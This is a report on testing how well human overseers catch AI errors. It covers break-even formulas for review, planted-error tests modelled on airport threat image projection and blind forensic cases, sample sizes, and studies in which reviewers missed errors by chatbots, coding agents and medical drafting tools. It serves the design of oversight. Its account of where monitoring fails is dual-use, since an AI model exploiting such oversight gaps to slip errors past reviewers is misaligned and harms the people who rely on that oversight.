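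- The system makes 400 errors.
- The reviewers correct 120 of them and miss 280.
- They also overturn 480 of the 9,600 correct decisions.
- After review, 280 + 480 = 760 decisions are wrong.

Review has almost doubled the number of errors. The reviewers changed 600 decisions, or 6% of the total, but only one in five of those changes was right. An auditor who merely compared the 6% with the 4% error rate might think the reviewers were doing their job.

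Let p be the error prevalence, D the detection rate and F the false override rate. Review removes a share p × D of errors from the total and adds a share (1 − p) × F. If all errors are equally costly, it helps only when:

D ÷ F > (1 − p) ÷ p

If 4% of the AI system's decisions are wrong, reviewers fix more errors than they create only when their detection rate is more than 24 times their false override rate (0.96 ÷ 0.04 = 24). Reviewers who catch 30% of errors must therefore wrongly overturn fewer than 1.25% of correct decisions. If they overturn 5%, then even if they catch every error, they would fix 400 errors and create 480 in every 10,000 decisions.

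Telling these reviewers to be more cautious could keep their review from doing net harm, but it would still be nearly useless. Their d′ is about 1.1. In the standard model, which assumes two bell curves of equal width, their best policy is to object only when the evidence is at least 24 times as likely for a wrong decision as for a correct one. They would then fix about five errors and create about three. To catch 60% of the errors and still break even, they would need a d′ of about 2.2.

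Errors are rarely equally costly, though. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best criterion depends on the costs and benefits of the different outcomes, and so does the break-even point. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a wrong override, the detection rate has to exceed only 24 ÷ k times the false override rate. For the same reviewers, counting the harm of one wrong override as 1:

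| Harm of a missed error | Harm without review | Harm with review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 620 | Review makes things much worse |
| 1 | 400 | 760 | Review makes things worse |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 | Break-even |
| 10 | 4,000 | 3,280 | Review reduces harm by 18% |

A missed tumour may well be more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up scan, and if so, these reviewers are worth having. But when a judge wrongly overrides a recommendation to release a defendant, the override itself puts someone in jail, so the first row may be more accurate. An agency that both grants and refuses applications should do the calculation separately for each kind of decision, because wrongly changing an approval to a refusal harms a different party from wrongly changing a refusal to an approval.

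People will disagree about the value of k. In their own comparison, Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by calculating the range of values for which one arrangement is better than another. Here, review helps if a missed error is more than four times as bad as a wrong override. A regulator can often judge whether it is without agreeing on an exact figure. The calculation leaves out the reviewers' pay and any delay, so the true break-even point is somewhat higher than four.

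The result also depends heavily on the system's error rate. At 20%, the same reviewers would help even at equal costs, because they would need a ratio of only 4 and theirs is 6. At 1%, they would need a ratio of 99, and in 10,000 cases they would correct 30 of the 100 errors and create 495 new ones. Reviewers who were useful with an old model can therefore become harmful after an upgrade even if they work the same way, so an organisation should repeat the calculation whenever the error rate changes.

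### Each overseer or the average

Total harm depends on the team's average catch rate, weighted by caseload, so the break-even calculation should use that average. But an applicant's file usually goes to one reviewer. If ten reviewers have equal caseloads, and nine each catch 70% of errors while the tenth catches none, the team averages 63%. It passes a 60% mark even though one applicant in ten has a reviewer who catches no errors.

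American laboratory rules use both levels. According to eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, most tests produce a score for the laboratory as a whole, but everyone who examines Pap smears must pass individually each year. The laboratory must make sure they do, and the government can penalise it if it does not. This partly answers Green's worry that organisations use overseers to take the blame, because the duty stays with the employer.

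Individual scores are less reliable because they depend on fewer cases. On a test with ten planted errors and a pass mark of eight, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run would fail about a third of the time, while one who catches only 60% would pass about one time in six. The Pap smear rules give a second test to anyone who fails, which makes it less likely that a capable reviewer is failed by chance. A reasonable rule for AI oversight would require the team to meet the full mark and each reviewer to meet a lower minimum, with a retest before any serious consequence.

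### One mark for every field or a mark based on harm

No single pass mark would suit every field, because the break-even ratio changes with the error rate and the costs. A single legal figure, such as "overseers must catch 80% of errors", would be easy to understand and enforce, but a figure that is demanding in one field will be too lax in another. Even within laboratory medicine, US regulators use different marks: 80% for most tests, 90% for Pap smears and 100% for blood grouping, where a mistake can kill. EU rules require drowsiness warnings in cars to have 40% sensitivity, which would be unacceptable for any of these tests.

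Article 14 requires oversight to fit the risk, which allows for different pass marks. Sterz and colleagues read the article as setting a minimum level of effectiveness, but they accept that the same oversight might be effective in one context and not in another.

The alternative is to fix the method in law and let the pass mark depend on the harm at stake. A regulator would decide, for each type of use, how much worse a missed error is than a wrong override. The organisation would measure how often its system is wrong, and the formula would give the ratio of detection to false overrides that its reviewers must exceed. The regulator should set the harm ratio, because an organisation could choose one that gives a pass mark its reviewers already meet.

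Organisations could still manipulate the error rate. Overstating it makes the oversight test easier, as the 20% example shows. But a provider must also meet the Act's separate accuracy requirements, and a high error rate makes that harder. If regulators required the same figure for both, they would remove most of the incentive to overstate it.

Break-even is also a very low standard. Reviewers who never overturn a correct decision can meet it by catching just 1% of errors, even though they miss the other 99%. A harm-based pass mark must therefore also limit how many serious errors may remain after review. For loan decisions, a regulator might accept a few missed errors per thousand if applicants can appeal. For blood grouping, the limit would be close to zero, and human review might not meet it even at the highest detection rate measured so far.

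## Running a test with planted errors

An organisation's records show which errors its overseers corrected but not which ones they missed, because a missed error looks like a correct output in the file. To calculate a detection rate, a tester usually has to plant known errors among the overseer's ordinary cases. Airports and forensic laboratories have done this for years. Their scores are of little use for judging AI oversight, because their staff examine bags and evidence rather than AI output, but testers of AI oversight can use most of their method.

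### The procedure in order

Suppose an immigration department wants to know whether its officers notice false statements in machine-written summaries of applications, as the officer on Kémy Adé's file did not. The test would have eight steps:

1. Collect the system's real errors. The tester takes them from appeals, complaints and a recheck of a random sample of files. The random sample matters because appeals contain only errors that somebody noticed.
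2. Build realistic planted errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgment in science, has testers establish the right answer independently, keep a verified reference and then introduce one known change. Here the tester could copy a closed file with an accurate summary, change the names, and replace the job duties in the summary with invented ones of the kind the system has produced before.
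3. Ask independent experts to confirm each case. People who did not build it check that the planted statement is false, that the file contains enough to show this, and that everything else is right. They also confirm a set of entirely correct summaries, which the tester needs for the false override rate.
4. Mix the cases into ordinary work. They arrive through the usual queue, a few at a time.
5. Hide which cases they are. Reference numbers, dates and formatting have to match the real ones, and only the testers can see the list.
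6. Record the response. The officer has to state what is wrong, because someone who rejects a summary over a harmless typing error has not caught the invented duties. If the overseer watches a running system, the tester also records the time.
7. Withdraw the case before it can do harm. Whatever the officer decides, the software stops the decision from leaving the department.
8. Score both kinds of case: the planted errors give the detection rate, and the correct summaries give the false override rate.

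### Threat Image Projection at airports

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which they hardly ever see. Threat Image Projection (TIP), which many countries require, adds a stored X-ray image of such an object to the image of a passenger's bag. Airports usually do this to between 1% and 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

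EU law already includes a planted-error test with a pass mark and a consequence for failing it. Screeners whose detection rate falls below that mark need extra training and must pass a test before they return to work. In the recitals to one of its aviation-security regulations, the European Commission also called for a review of the TIP requirements at least every two years, particularly the size of the image library.

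Buser and colleagues analysed four years of TIP records from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and 1,199,838 planted images. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. They cite a reliability of 0.7 as enough for a first indication, but say it should be at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person.

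Measuring a screener's detection rate with a reliability of 0.8 required 159 planted images in the first half-year and 324 in the eighth, when 82% of the screeners saw fewer than that. Planted images appeared in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to check about 11,000 bags to see 324. The number rose because the average detection rate had climbed above 90%, which left most scores close together near the top. The screeners may have become more skilled or may have learned to recognize the images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. The airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images each, with four views of every object, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year.

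The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with hidden weapons and dummy bombs. Screeners found 79% of these objects, less than their TIP scores would suggest. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above the average had about one and a half times the odds of finding an object as a screener with an average score. TIP can therefore rank screeners, but a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

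Some of the planted images are also too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners found about a third unrealistic, either because the object seemed to pass through something else in the bag or because no terrorist would have put it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat lay on loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

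The airport's TIP data also lacked a false override rate. The system recorded only the total number of times screeners stopped ordinary bags, and many of those stops were correct, for instance because a passenger had packed too much liquid. One remedy is to show complete pre-recorded images of bags, some of them harmless. Experts can remove unrealistic images beforehand, but the method works only where screeners cannot see the actual bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, found reliable scores for checked luggage, where the system used such images, but not for cabin bags. A department that reviews files on a screen can avoid this problem by building the whole file.

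### Fake cases in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, goes further and invents entire cases. It was set up after "a notorious public failure of justice", in the words of *Science, evidence, law, and justice*. Accredited laboratories must take regular proficiency tests, but their analysts usually know that they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms*, a paper on part of the Houston programme, notes that such tests tend to be easy and that analysts may behave differently when they take them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 study in which researchers sent American laboratories both declared and disguised samples. The laboratories made more errors of both kinds on the disguised ones.

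In Houston, a quality division separate from the laboratory sections runs the programme. Its staff take a suspect's name from a fake-name website, choose a street address from an online map and obtain a genuine police case number. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration and pack it in the kit the police use. Several officers have allowed the division to submit requests in their names. By 2018 the division was aiming for fake cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly work.

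Between September 2015 and the end of 2018 the division submitted 973 fake cases. Analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as fakes. Drug analysts recognised the most, 31 out of 284. Analysts spotted several fakes by the neat handwriting on the forms, and one by a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would hold it. Two drug analysts who worked near each other noticed that their samples produced almost identical spectra. The division's staff now disguise their handwriting, sometimes by using the wrong hand. An analyst who spots a fake must explain how they knew and gets a coffee-shop gift card, while one who guesses wrong pays a dollar.

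The perfect score over 901 cases combines sections that do different work, so it doesn't show how reliable each section is. The biology section had completed only 16 cases. If its analysts had an error rate of 17%, they would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 16 cases. For toxicology, with 381 cases, the corresponding error rate is 0.8%. Some of the marking was also lenient. An analyst who developed no fingerprints on an object still passed after using the right sequence of techniques. The firearms section's own managers made the evidence and judged the results, so its tests were less independent than those in the rest of the programme.

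A few results did surprise the quality division, and each time the division had made the mistake. One analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the division had contaminated the sample. In an AI oversight test, a similar mistake by the testers would cause a correct reviewer to be marked wrong.

The programme also exposed a fault that a test of chemical analysis would have missed. A supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work on some drug packaging, and the laboratory added a third check. All 901 cases passed, evidently including this one, so its score did not reflect the fault.

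Costs were modest except for the blood used in toxicology. Toxicology supplies cost $28,901 in 2018, while supplies for all the other sections combined cost about $1,100. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

### Covert tests by outsiders

An outsider can also test the whole system by trying to get something past it. In 2015, undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general got banned items through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts at dozens of airports, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*. ABC News first reported the figure, and officials confirmed it to CNN.

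The American result is close to a worst case, so it does not mean that screeners detect 4% of threats. Good Morning America quotes a former head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), John Pistole, who told lawmakers in 2013 that red-team testers know the agency's protocols exactly and can conceal items in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could manage. At the European airport, which ran its own covert tests, the odds of finding the object in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. A score therefore means little unless the tester also publishes how hard the test was. In the American case nobody can, because the TSA classifies the validated results and their analysis as Secret, as the inspector general told Congress (Roth, 2015).

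A covert test also does not show who or what failed. After a later round of tests at eight airports, investigators blamed technology, human error and the TSA's own procedures, according to The Washington Times (2015). Covert tests are also infrequent. Roth (2016) counted eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004 in *Frustrated Travelers*, which is far too few to score anyone. TIP, by contrast, gave each of the European airport's screeners an average of 345 planted images every six months.

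Outside tests are still worth having, because an organisation that plants errors to test its own overseers chooses the errors and has an interest in the result. A regulator could submit fictitious applications of a kind that the department's AI system is known to summarise badly. Some of these applications might never reach an officer, and a test confined to the officers' queue could not show that.

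### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts an artificial baggage-screening task in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose fourfold. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

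The effect also appears among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a city hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cancer cases from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours, so half the cases they saw were cancers.

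| | In ordinary work, about 1% cancers | In the test session, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in ordinary work. The settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew that the session was a study. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, because people should try harder with patients they believe are real.

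Most of the effect seems to come from a change in how readily people object. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (c) rose sharply, so they needed more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. Caruso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller than their average. The radiologists' figures fit this pattern only partly. Their c fell from about 0.16 in ordinary work to −0.28 in the session, but their d′ also rose, from about 1.4 to 1.8. With only 50 cancers, part of that rise could be due to chance.

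A test with many planted errors therefore overstates how well the overseer catches errors in ordinary work. If the hospital had set a pass mark of 80% for detection, its radiologists would have passed in the session with 88% and failed in ordinary work with 70%, on the same cancers. An immigration officer who spends an afternoon on 40 summaries, half of them false, soon learns to expect false ones. In ordinary work, where perhaps one summary in a hundred is false, the same officer will miss a larger share of them.

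The acceptable rate of planted errors depends on how often the system is wrong. If 4% of its outputs are wrong, planting errors in another 1% of cases hardly changes the overseer's experience. If the system errs once in a thousand cases, the same planting makes errors about eleven times as common. The tester can then plant errors at a lower rate or keep planting them permanently. Because TIP runs permanently, the raised share of threats is part of a screener's normal working conditions, and the score measures performance under those conditions. A department that planted errors for one month and then stopped could not claim that its score still applied.

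Continually planting errors might also improve detection, but the evidence is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that scattering known targets through a letter search, with feedback afterwards, helped people mainly to find the same letter that the known targets had shown. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. In simulated breast screening, inserted test cases did no better than having two people read each image. An organisation should use planted errors to measure oversight and not rely on them to improve it.

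### How many planted errors a test needs

A reviewer who catches exactly 80% of errors in the long run has a 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, chance of catching all 14 planted errors in a test. That is below 5%, so a perfect score on 14 errors shows with 95% confidence that the reviewer's true rate is above 80%. A perfect score on 13 is not quite enough, because the same reviewer would have a 5.5% chance of achieving it. A test that allows one miss needs 22 planted errors.

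A test this short is very hard to pass, even for good reviewers:

| Planted errors | Catches needed to show a rate above 80% | Chance that a reviewer who really catches 90% will pass |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 23% |
| 22 | 21 | 34% |
| 30 | 28 | 41% |
| 100 | 87 | 88% |

It also matters who bears the burden of proof when a result is unclear. With 20 planted errors, a reviewer has to catch all 20 to show a catch rate above 80%, and only a score of 12 or fewer shows a rate below it. Any score from 13 to 19 is inconclusive. A proof-of-effectiveness duty puts the burden on the organisation, so legally an unclear result would mean that the organisation has not yet met the duty, but it would be unfair to treat the same result as proof that an employee is incompetent.

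Testing a whole team gives larger numbers, but less information than they suggest. Suppose ten reviewers each get 20 planted errors. Reviewers differ in skill, so two results from the same person tend to resemble each other more than two results from different people. Statisticians express this as a correlation, here assumed to be 0.1, and divide the total by a correction:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

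The 200 results are equivalent to 200 ÷ 2.9, or about 69, independent ones. To show a rate above 80%, the team therefore has to catch about 88% of the planted errors, rather than the 85% that would be enough if all 200 results were independent. Doubling the errors to 40 per reviewer raises the effective number of results only to about 82, while doubling the number of reviewers raises it to about 138. With ten reviewers, the effective number can't exceed 100, however many errors the tester plants. An organisation needs this correction if the ten reviewers represent a larger or changing staff, but can ignore it if it only wants to know about these ten people.

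Measuring false overrides takes even larger samples because they should be rare. In the earlier example, reviewers who caught 30% of errors had to overturn fewer than 1.25% of correct decisions to do more good than harm. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 239 correct cases with no false overrides. Having experts recheck the changes that reviewers make in their ordinary work takes less work, because these changes are few and include every false override.

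If the tester plants errors in 1% of files, a reviewer has to handle 2,000 files to see 20 planted errors, which takes 100 working days at 20 files a day. A small office may not be able to prove anything about individual reviewers within a year, in which case it would have to pool its results with other offices that use the same system.

### How the test goes wrong

| Fault | How it shows | Remedy |
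|---|---|---|
| Staff recognise the planted cases | They can explain how they knew, and they score better on the cases they suspected | Reward them for reporting suspicions, and calculate the score with and without those cases |
| Somebody has warned the staff | Review times and overrides jump when the test begins and fall when it ends | Spread the test over months and let fewer people know the dates |
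| The errors are too easy | Almost everyone scores above 90% | Replace the errors that everyone catches |
| The errors are unlike the system's own | Reviewers do well on the test, but appeals and rechecks keep turning up real errors they missed | Match the types and proportions in the log of real errors |
| The answer key is wrong | Several good reviewers give the same "wrong" answer | Recheck the case before scoring anyone |

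All but the last of these faults normally raise the score, so a poor result is harder to explain away than a good one.

Planted errors unlike the system's own are probably the biggest danger for AI oversight. A tester who is short of ideas will change a date or misspell a name, while a language model is more likely to write a fluent, plausible description of a job the applicant never had. Reviewers could become excellent at finding wrong dates and still miss invented jobs. The mix of errors also changes when the provider updates the system, so old planted errors may test for faults it no longer has.

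In 2000, American aviation officials proposed comparing how screeners performed on fictional threat images and on images of real threats (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000, *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*). A department could check its planted errors the same way by including some of its system's genuine past errors, unaltered, among them. If officers catch many more of the constructed errors than of the genuine ones, the constructed ones are too easy.

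### Deceiving staff and protecting the public

A hidden test deceives the people who take it, but the deception can be limited. The screeners at the European airport knew that TIP was monitoring them, and Houston's analysts know that fake cases exist. The radiologists in the mammogram study had given written consent, and the hospital's ethics board had approved it. In each programme the testers concealed which cases were planted, but not that some were. Staff who know this may be a little more alert as a result. That seems acceptable in return for their cooperation, which Houston relies on to find out what makes its fake cases recognisable.

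Employees have more reason to worry about how their scores are used. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP results, although many screeners see too few images for a reliable score. A missed error can also be the employer's fault, if it allows two minutes for a file that takes ten. A low score can justify retraining, but dismissal would need much stronger evidence.

The risk to the public is more serious, and the safest rule is never to plant an error in a real person's live case. If a tester altered a claimant's benefits file and the error was not withdrawn, the claimant could lose the payment. Evans and colleagues put fictitious names and numbers on old mammograms and blocked any official report. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report then learned that the case was a test, so nobody called a patient in. The researchers also used only screening images that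 radiologists read in batches hours or days after the scan, so a fake patient was unlikely to delay anyone's urgent care.

Fake cases can also end up in other records. Houston registers its invented suspects' fingerprints only in a local database, and limits these cases to property and nonviolent crimes so that examiners will not search the prints in state or federal databases. A separate check keeps the DNA profiles of staff and purchased samples out of the national DNA database. A benefits agency would have to keep planted cases out of its payment system, its statistics and any data it uses to train the AI.

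Some overseers cannot be tested live without risking harm. A tester cannot safely plant an error in a surgical robot during an operation to see whether the surgeon stops it. The tester has to use a simulator instead, and accept that the surgeon will know it is a test and expect something to go wrong.

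## What tests of overseers have found

In most experiments, people miss more of an AI system's errors than they catch. Overall detection rates range from 12% to 58%, and in one study the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the error.

### How a steady average can hide lost corrections

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Sampura Research led the work, and the team included one researcher from Stanford and one from the UK AI Security Institute. Between them, participants answered 3,957 questions like those an overseer of AI might face, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a chatbot was being deceptive.

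Some participants worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and each with a short reason. A third group worked with Google's Gemini, which split each question into smaller ones and filled in those it answered consistently. At least three people answered each question under each arrangement, and the researchers scored the most common answer.

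People working alone were right on 62.5% of the questions, and people with Sonnet's suggestions on 61.7%. The help looks harmless until the questions that Sonnet itself got wrong are separated out. On those, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, so for every 1,000 questions the results work out like this:

| | Right answers where Sonnet was right (653 questions) | Right answers where Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | All right answers |
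|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

With Sonnet's help, overseers gave 48 more right answers where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong, so their total hardly changed. But agreeing with a correct output adds nothing to it. Organisations have overseers to correct errors, and the 56 lost answers were such corrections. With Gemini's help, accuracy where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, but an organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have recorded an improvement, to 64.5%.

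The help made people less ready to object, and apparently also worse at telling when Sonnet was wrong. If a right answer where Sonnet was wrong counts as a detection, and a wrong answer where Sonnet was right counts as a false override, the criterion c rises from about 0.5 to 0.9. Sensitivity, d′, which measures how well people distinguished Sonnet's wrong answers from its right ones, falls from about 0.4 to 0.2. These figures are rough because some questions had more than two possible answers.

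This is partly because people rarely used the alternatives. In a set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's leading answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to the human, but on questions about cultural knowledge Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work.

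The study does not prove that the help caused the loss. The researchers ran each arrangement as a separate Prolific study and could not show that they had assigned people at random. They also defined Sonnet's errors by its answers when it worked alone, which sometimes differed from the answers participants saw. People working alone saw no AI answer, so 36.7% is the share of Sonnet's errors they could have corrected, not the share they noticed.

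But other research points the same way. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people two suggested answers where the AI had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly from adopting correct suggestions rather than overriding wrong ones. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested AI help for people checking the results of research papers. It brought no measurable advantage, and the people who had it detected fewer major errors.

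### Doctors checking messages and heart sounds

Professionals might be expected to do better than online participants. In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a simulation, each doctor read 18 messages from patients and could edit an AI-drafted reply before sending it. Four of the drafts contained errors:

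- a misspelled medicine;
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one dealt with them all. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only five doctors noticed the ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

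Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. An auditor who treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those doctors as careful reviewers.

No similar group of doctors answered the same messages without a draft, so the experiment does not measure automation bias.

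A popular remedy for automation bias is to make overseers form their own view before they see the AI's output. Schlicker and colleagues tested this in their heart-sound experiment. They randomly assigned 24 of the 48 participants to hear and classify each recording before seeing the AI's classification, after which they could change their answer. The other 24 saw the AI's classification first. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

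By the final ten recordings, when the AI was always wrong, the participants' accuracy had fallen to 58%. Because there were only two possible answers, this was also the share of the AI's errors they caught. Participants who saw the AI's verdict first caught 65%, while those who formed their own view first caught 52%, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

The participants who formed a view first gave initial answers that were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they had not become worse at listening. In the later stages, their initial answers were more accurate than their final ones, so they must have given up correct judgements after seeing a wrong verdict. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI, because confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in it.

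Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 reported it when asked directly about changes. Each group was small, and the decline was much steeper than most real faults would cause. In the last stage, the researchers paired each sound with the image of a different recording, which may have confused people. Even so, a hospital could not safely rely on its doctors to report that a diagnostic system had deteriorated.

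Lack of effort does not fully explain such results. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes studies in which nurses did not reliably recognise when an AI's predictions were right or wrong. The researchers concluded that the AI's help had changed how the nurses thought about their patients, and that the nurses had not consciously handed over the decision.

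### Supervising agents that write code

When an AI agent carries out a whole task, its overseer has more to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python supervise a coding agent on six tasks each. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

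Participants readily found the defects that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 defects that didn't. They fixed 28% of these in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first solutions had performed.

Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect survived, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was about the same in both rounds, though the detection rate nearly doubled. Confidence also didn't predict how detection rates differed between tasks, from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the easiest.

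The researchers traced where each of the 43 failures happened:

- in 6, the participant relied on the supplied checks alone;
- in 23, the participant did more, but only in a general way, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code;
- in 5, the participant tested a specific risk that had nothing to do with the defect;
- in 5, the participant produced evidence of the defect and misread it;
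- in 4, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

Most of these people did check the agent's work, but they checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and a refund of the same amount would, because the balance should then be zero. Audits that measure activity would have trouble detecting such failures, since a log would show tests and questions in most of the failed cases too.

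Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference does not show that more time would have raised the detection rate.

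Some experienced developers take similar shortcuts at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used agents daily, and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracked who caught which mistakes when a person ran three experiments with a team of AI agents. The human caught 12% of the agents' errors in two of the experiments and 26% in the other. These shares are low, but the agents also checked each other, and the human could not catch errors that an agent had already corrected. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human noticed results that made no physical or scientific sense, particularly when looking at charts.

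### Discriminatory advice and unfair marks

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether overseers correct discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game that tested whether they repaid money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

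About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often. Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The bias still affected their choices. Professionals deciding alone somewhat preferred women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

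Most participants, however, would have earned more by following either AI every time, so those with the biased one had a financial reason not to correct it. Employers can create the same conflict. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

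Exam marks make a cleaner test because the right answer is known. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a student's work with a deliberately wrong mark. For example, a student with four of five answers correct deserved an eight, but the suggested mark was five. The study varied only whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient and whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers took part, all in Greece.

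The researchers measured how far the teacher's revised mark remained from the fair one. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that for harsh marks, this gap was 22% larger when the label said AI. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. The work and the wrong mark were identical, so teachers corrected the same harsh mark less fully because they thought it came from AI. Tests that plant errors should therefore present them as the AI's output, because overseers may correct an error more fully when it seems to come from a colleague.

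### When overseers did catch errors

The best-known success outside the laboratory is in child welfare. Green's exception was Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Walter's article in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, cites child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's incorrect advice. These cases show that staff can correct an algorithm's errors at work, but they do not give a correction rate to compare with the experiments.

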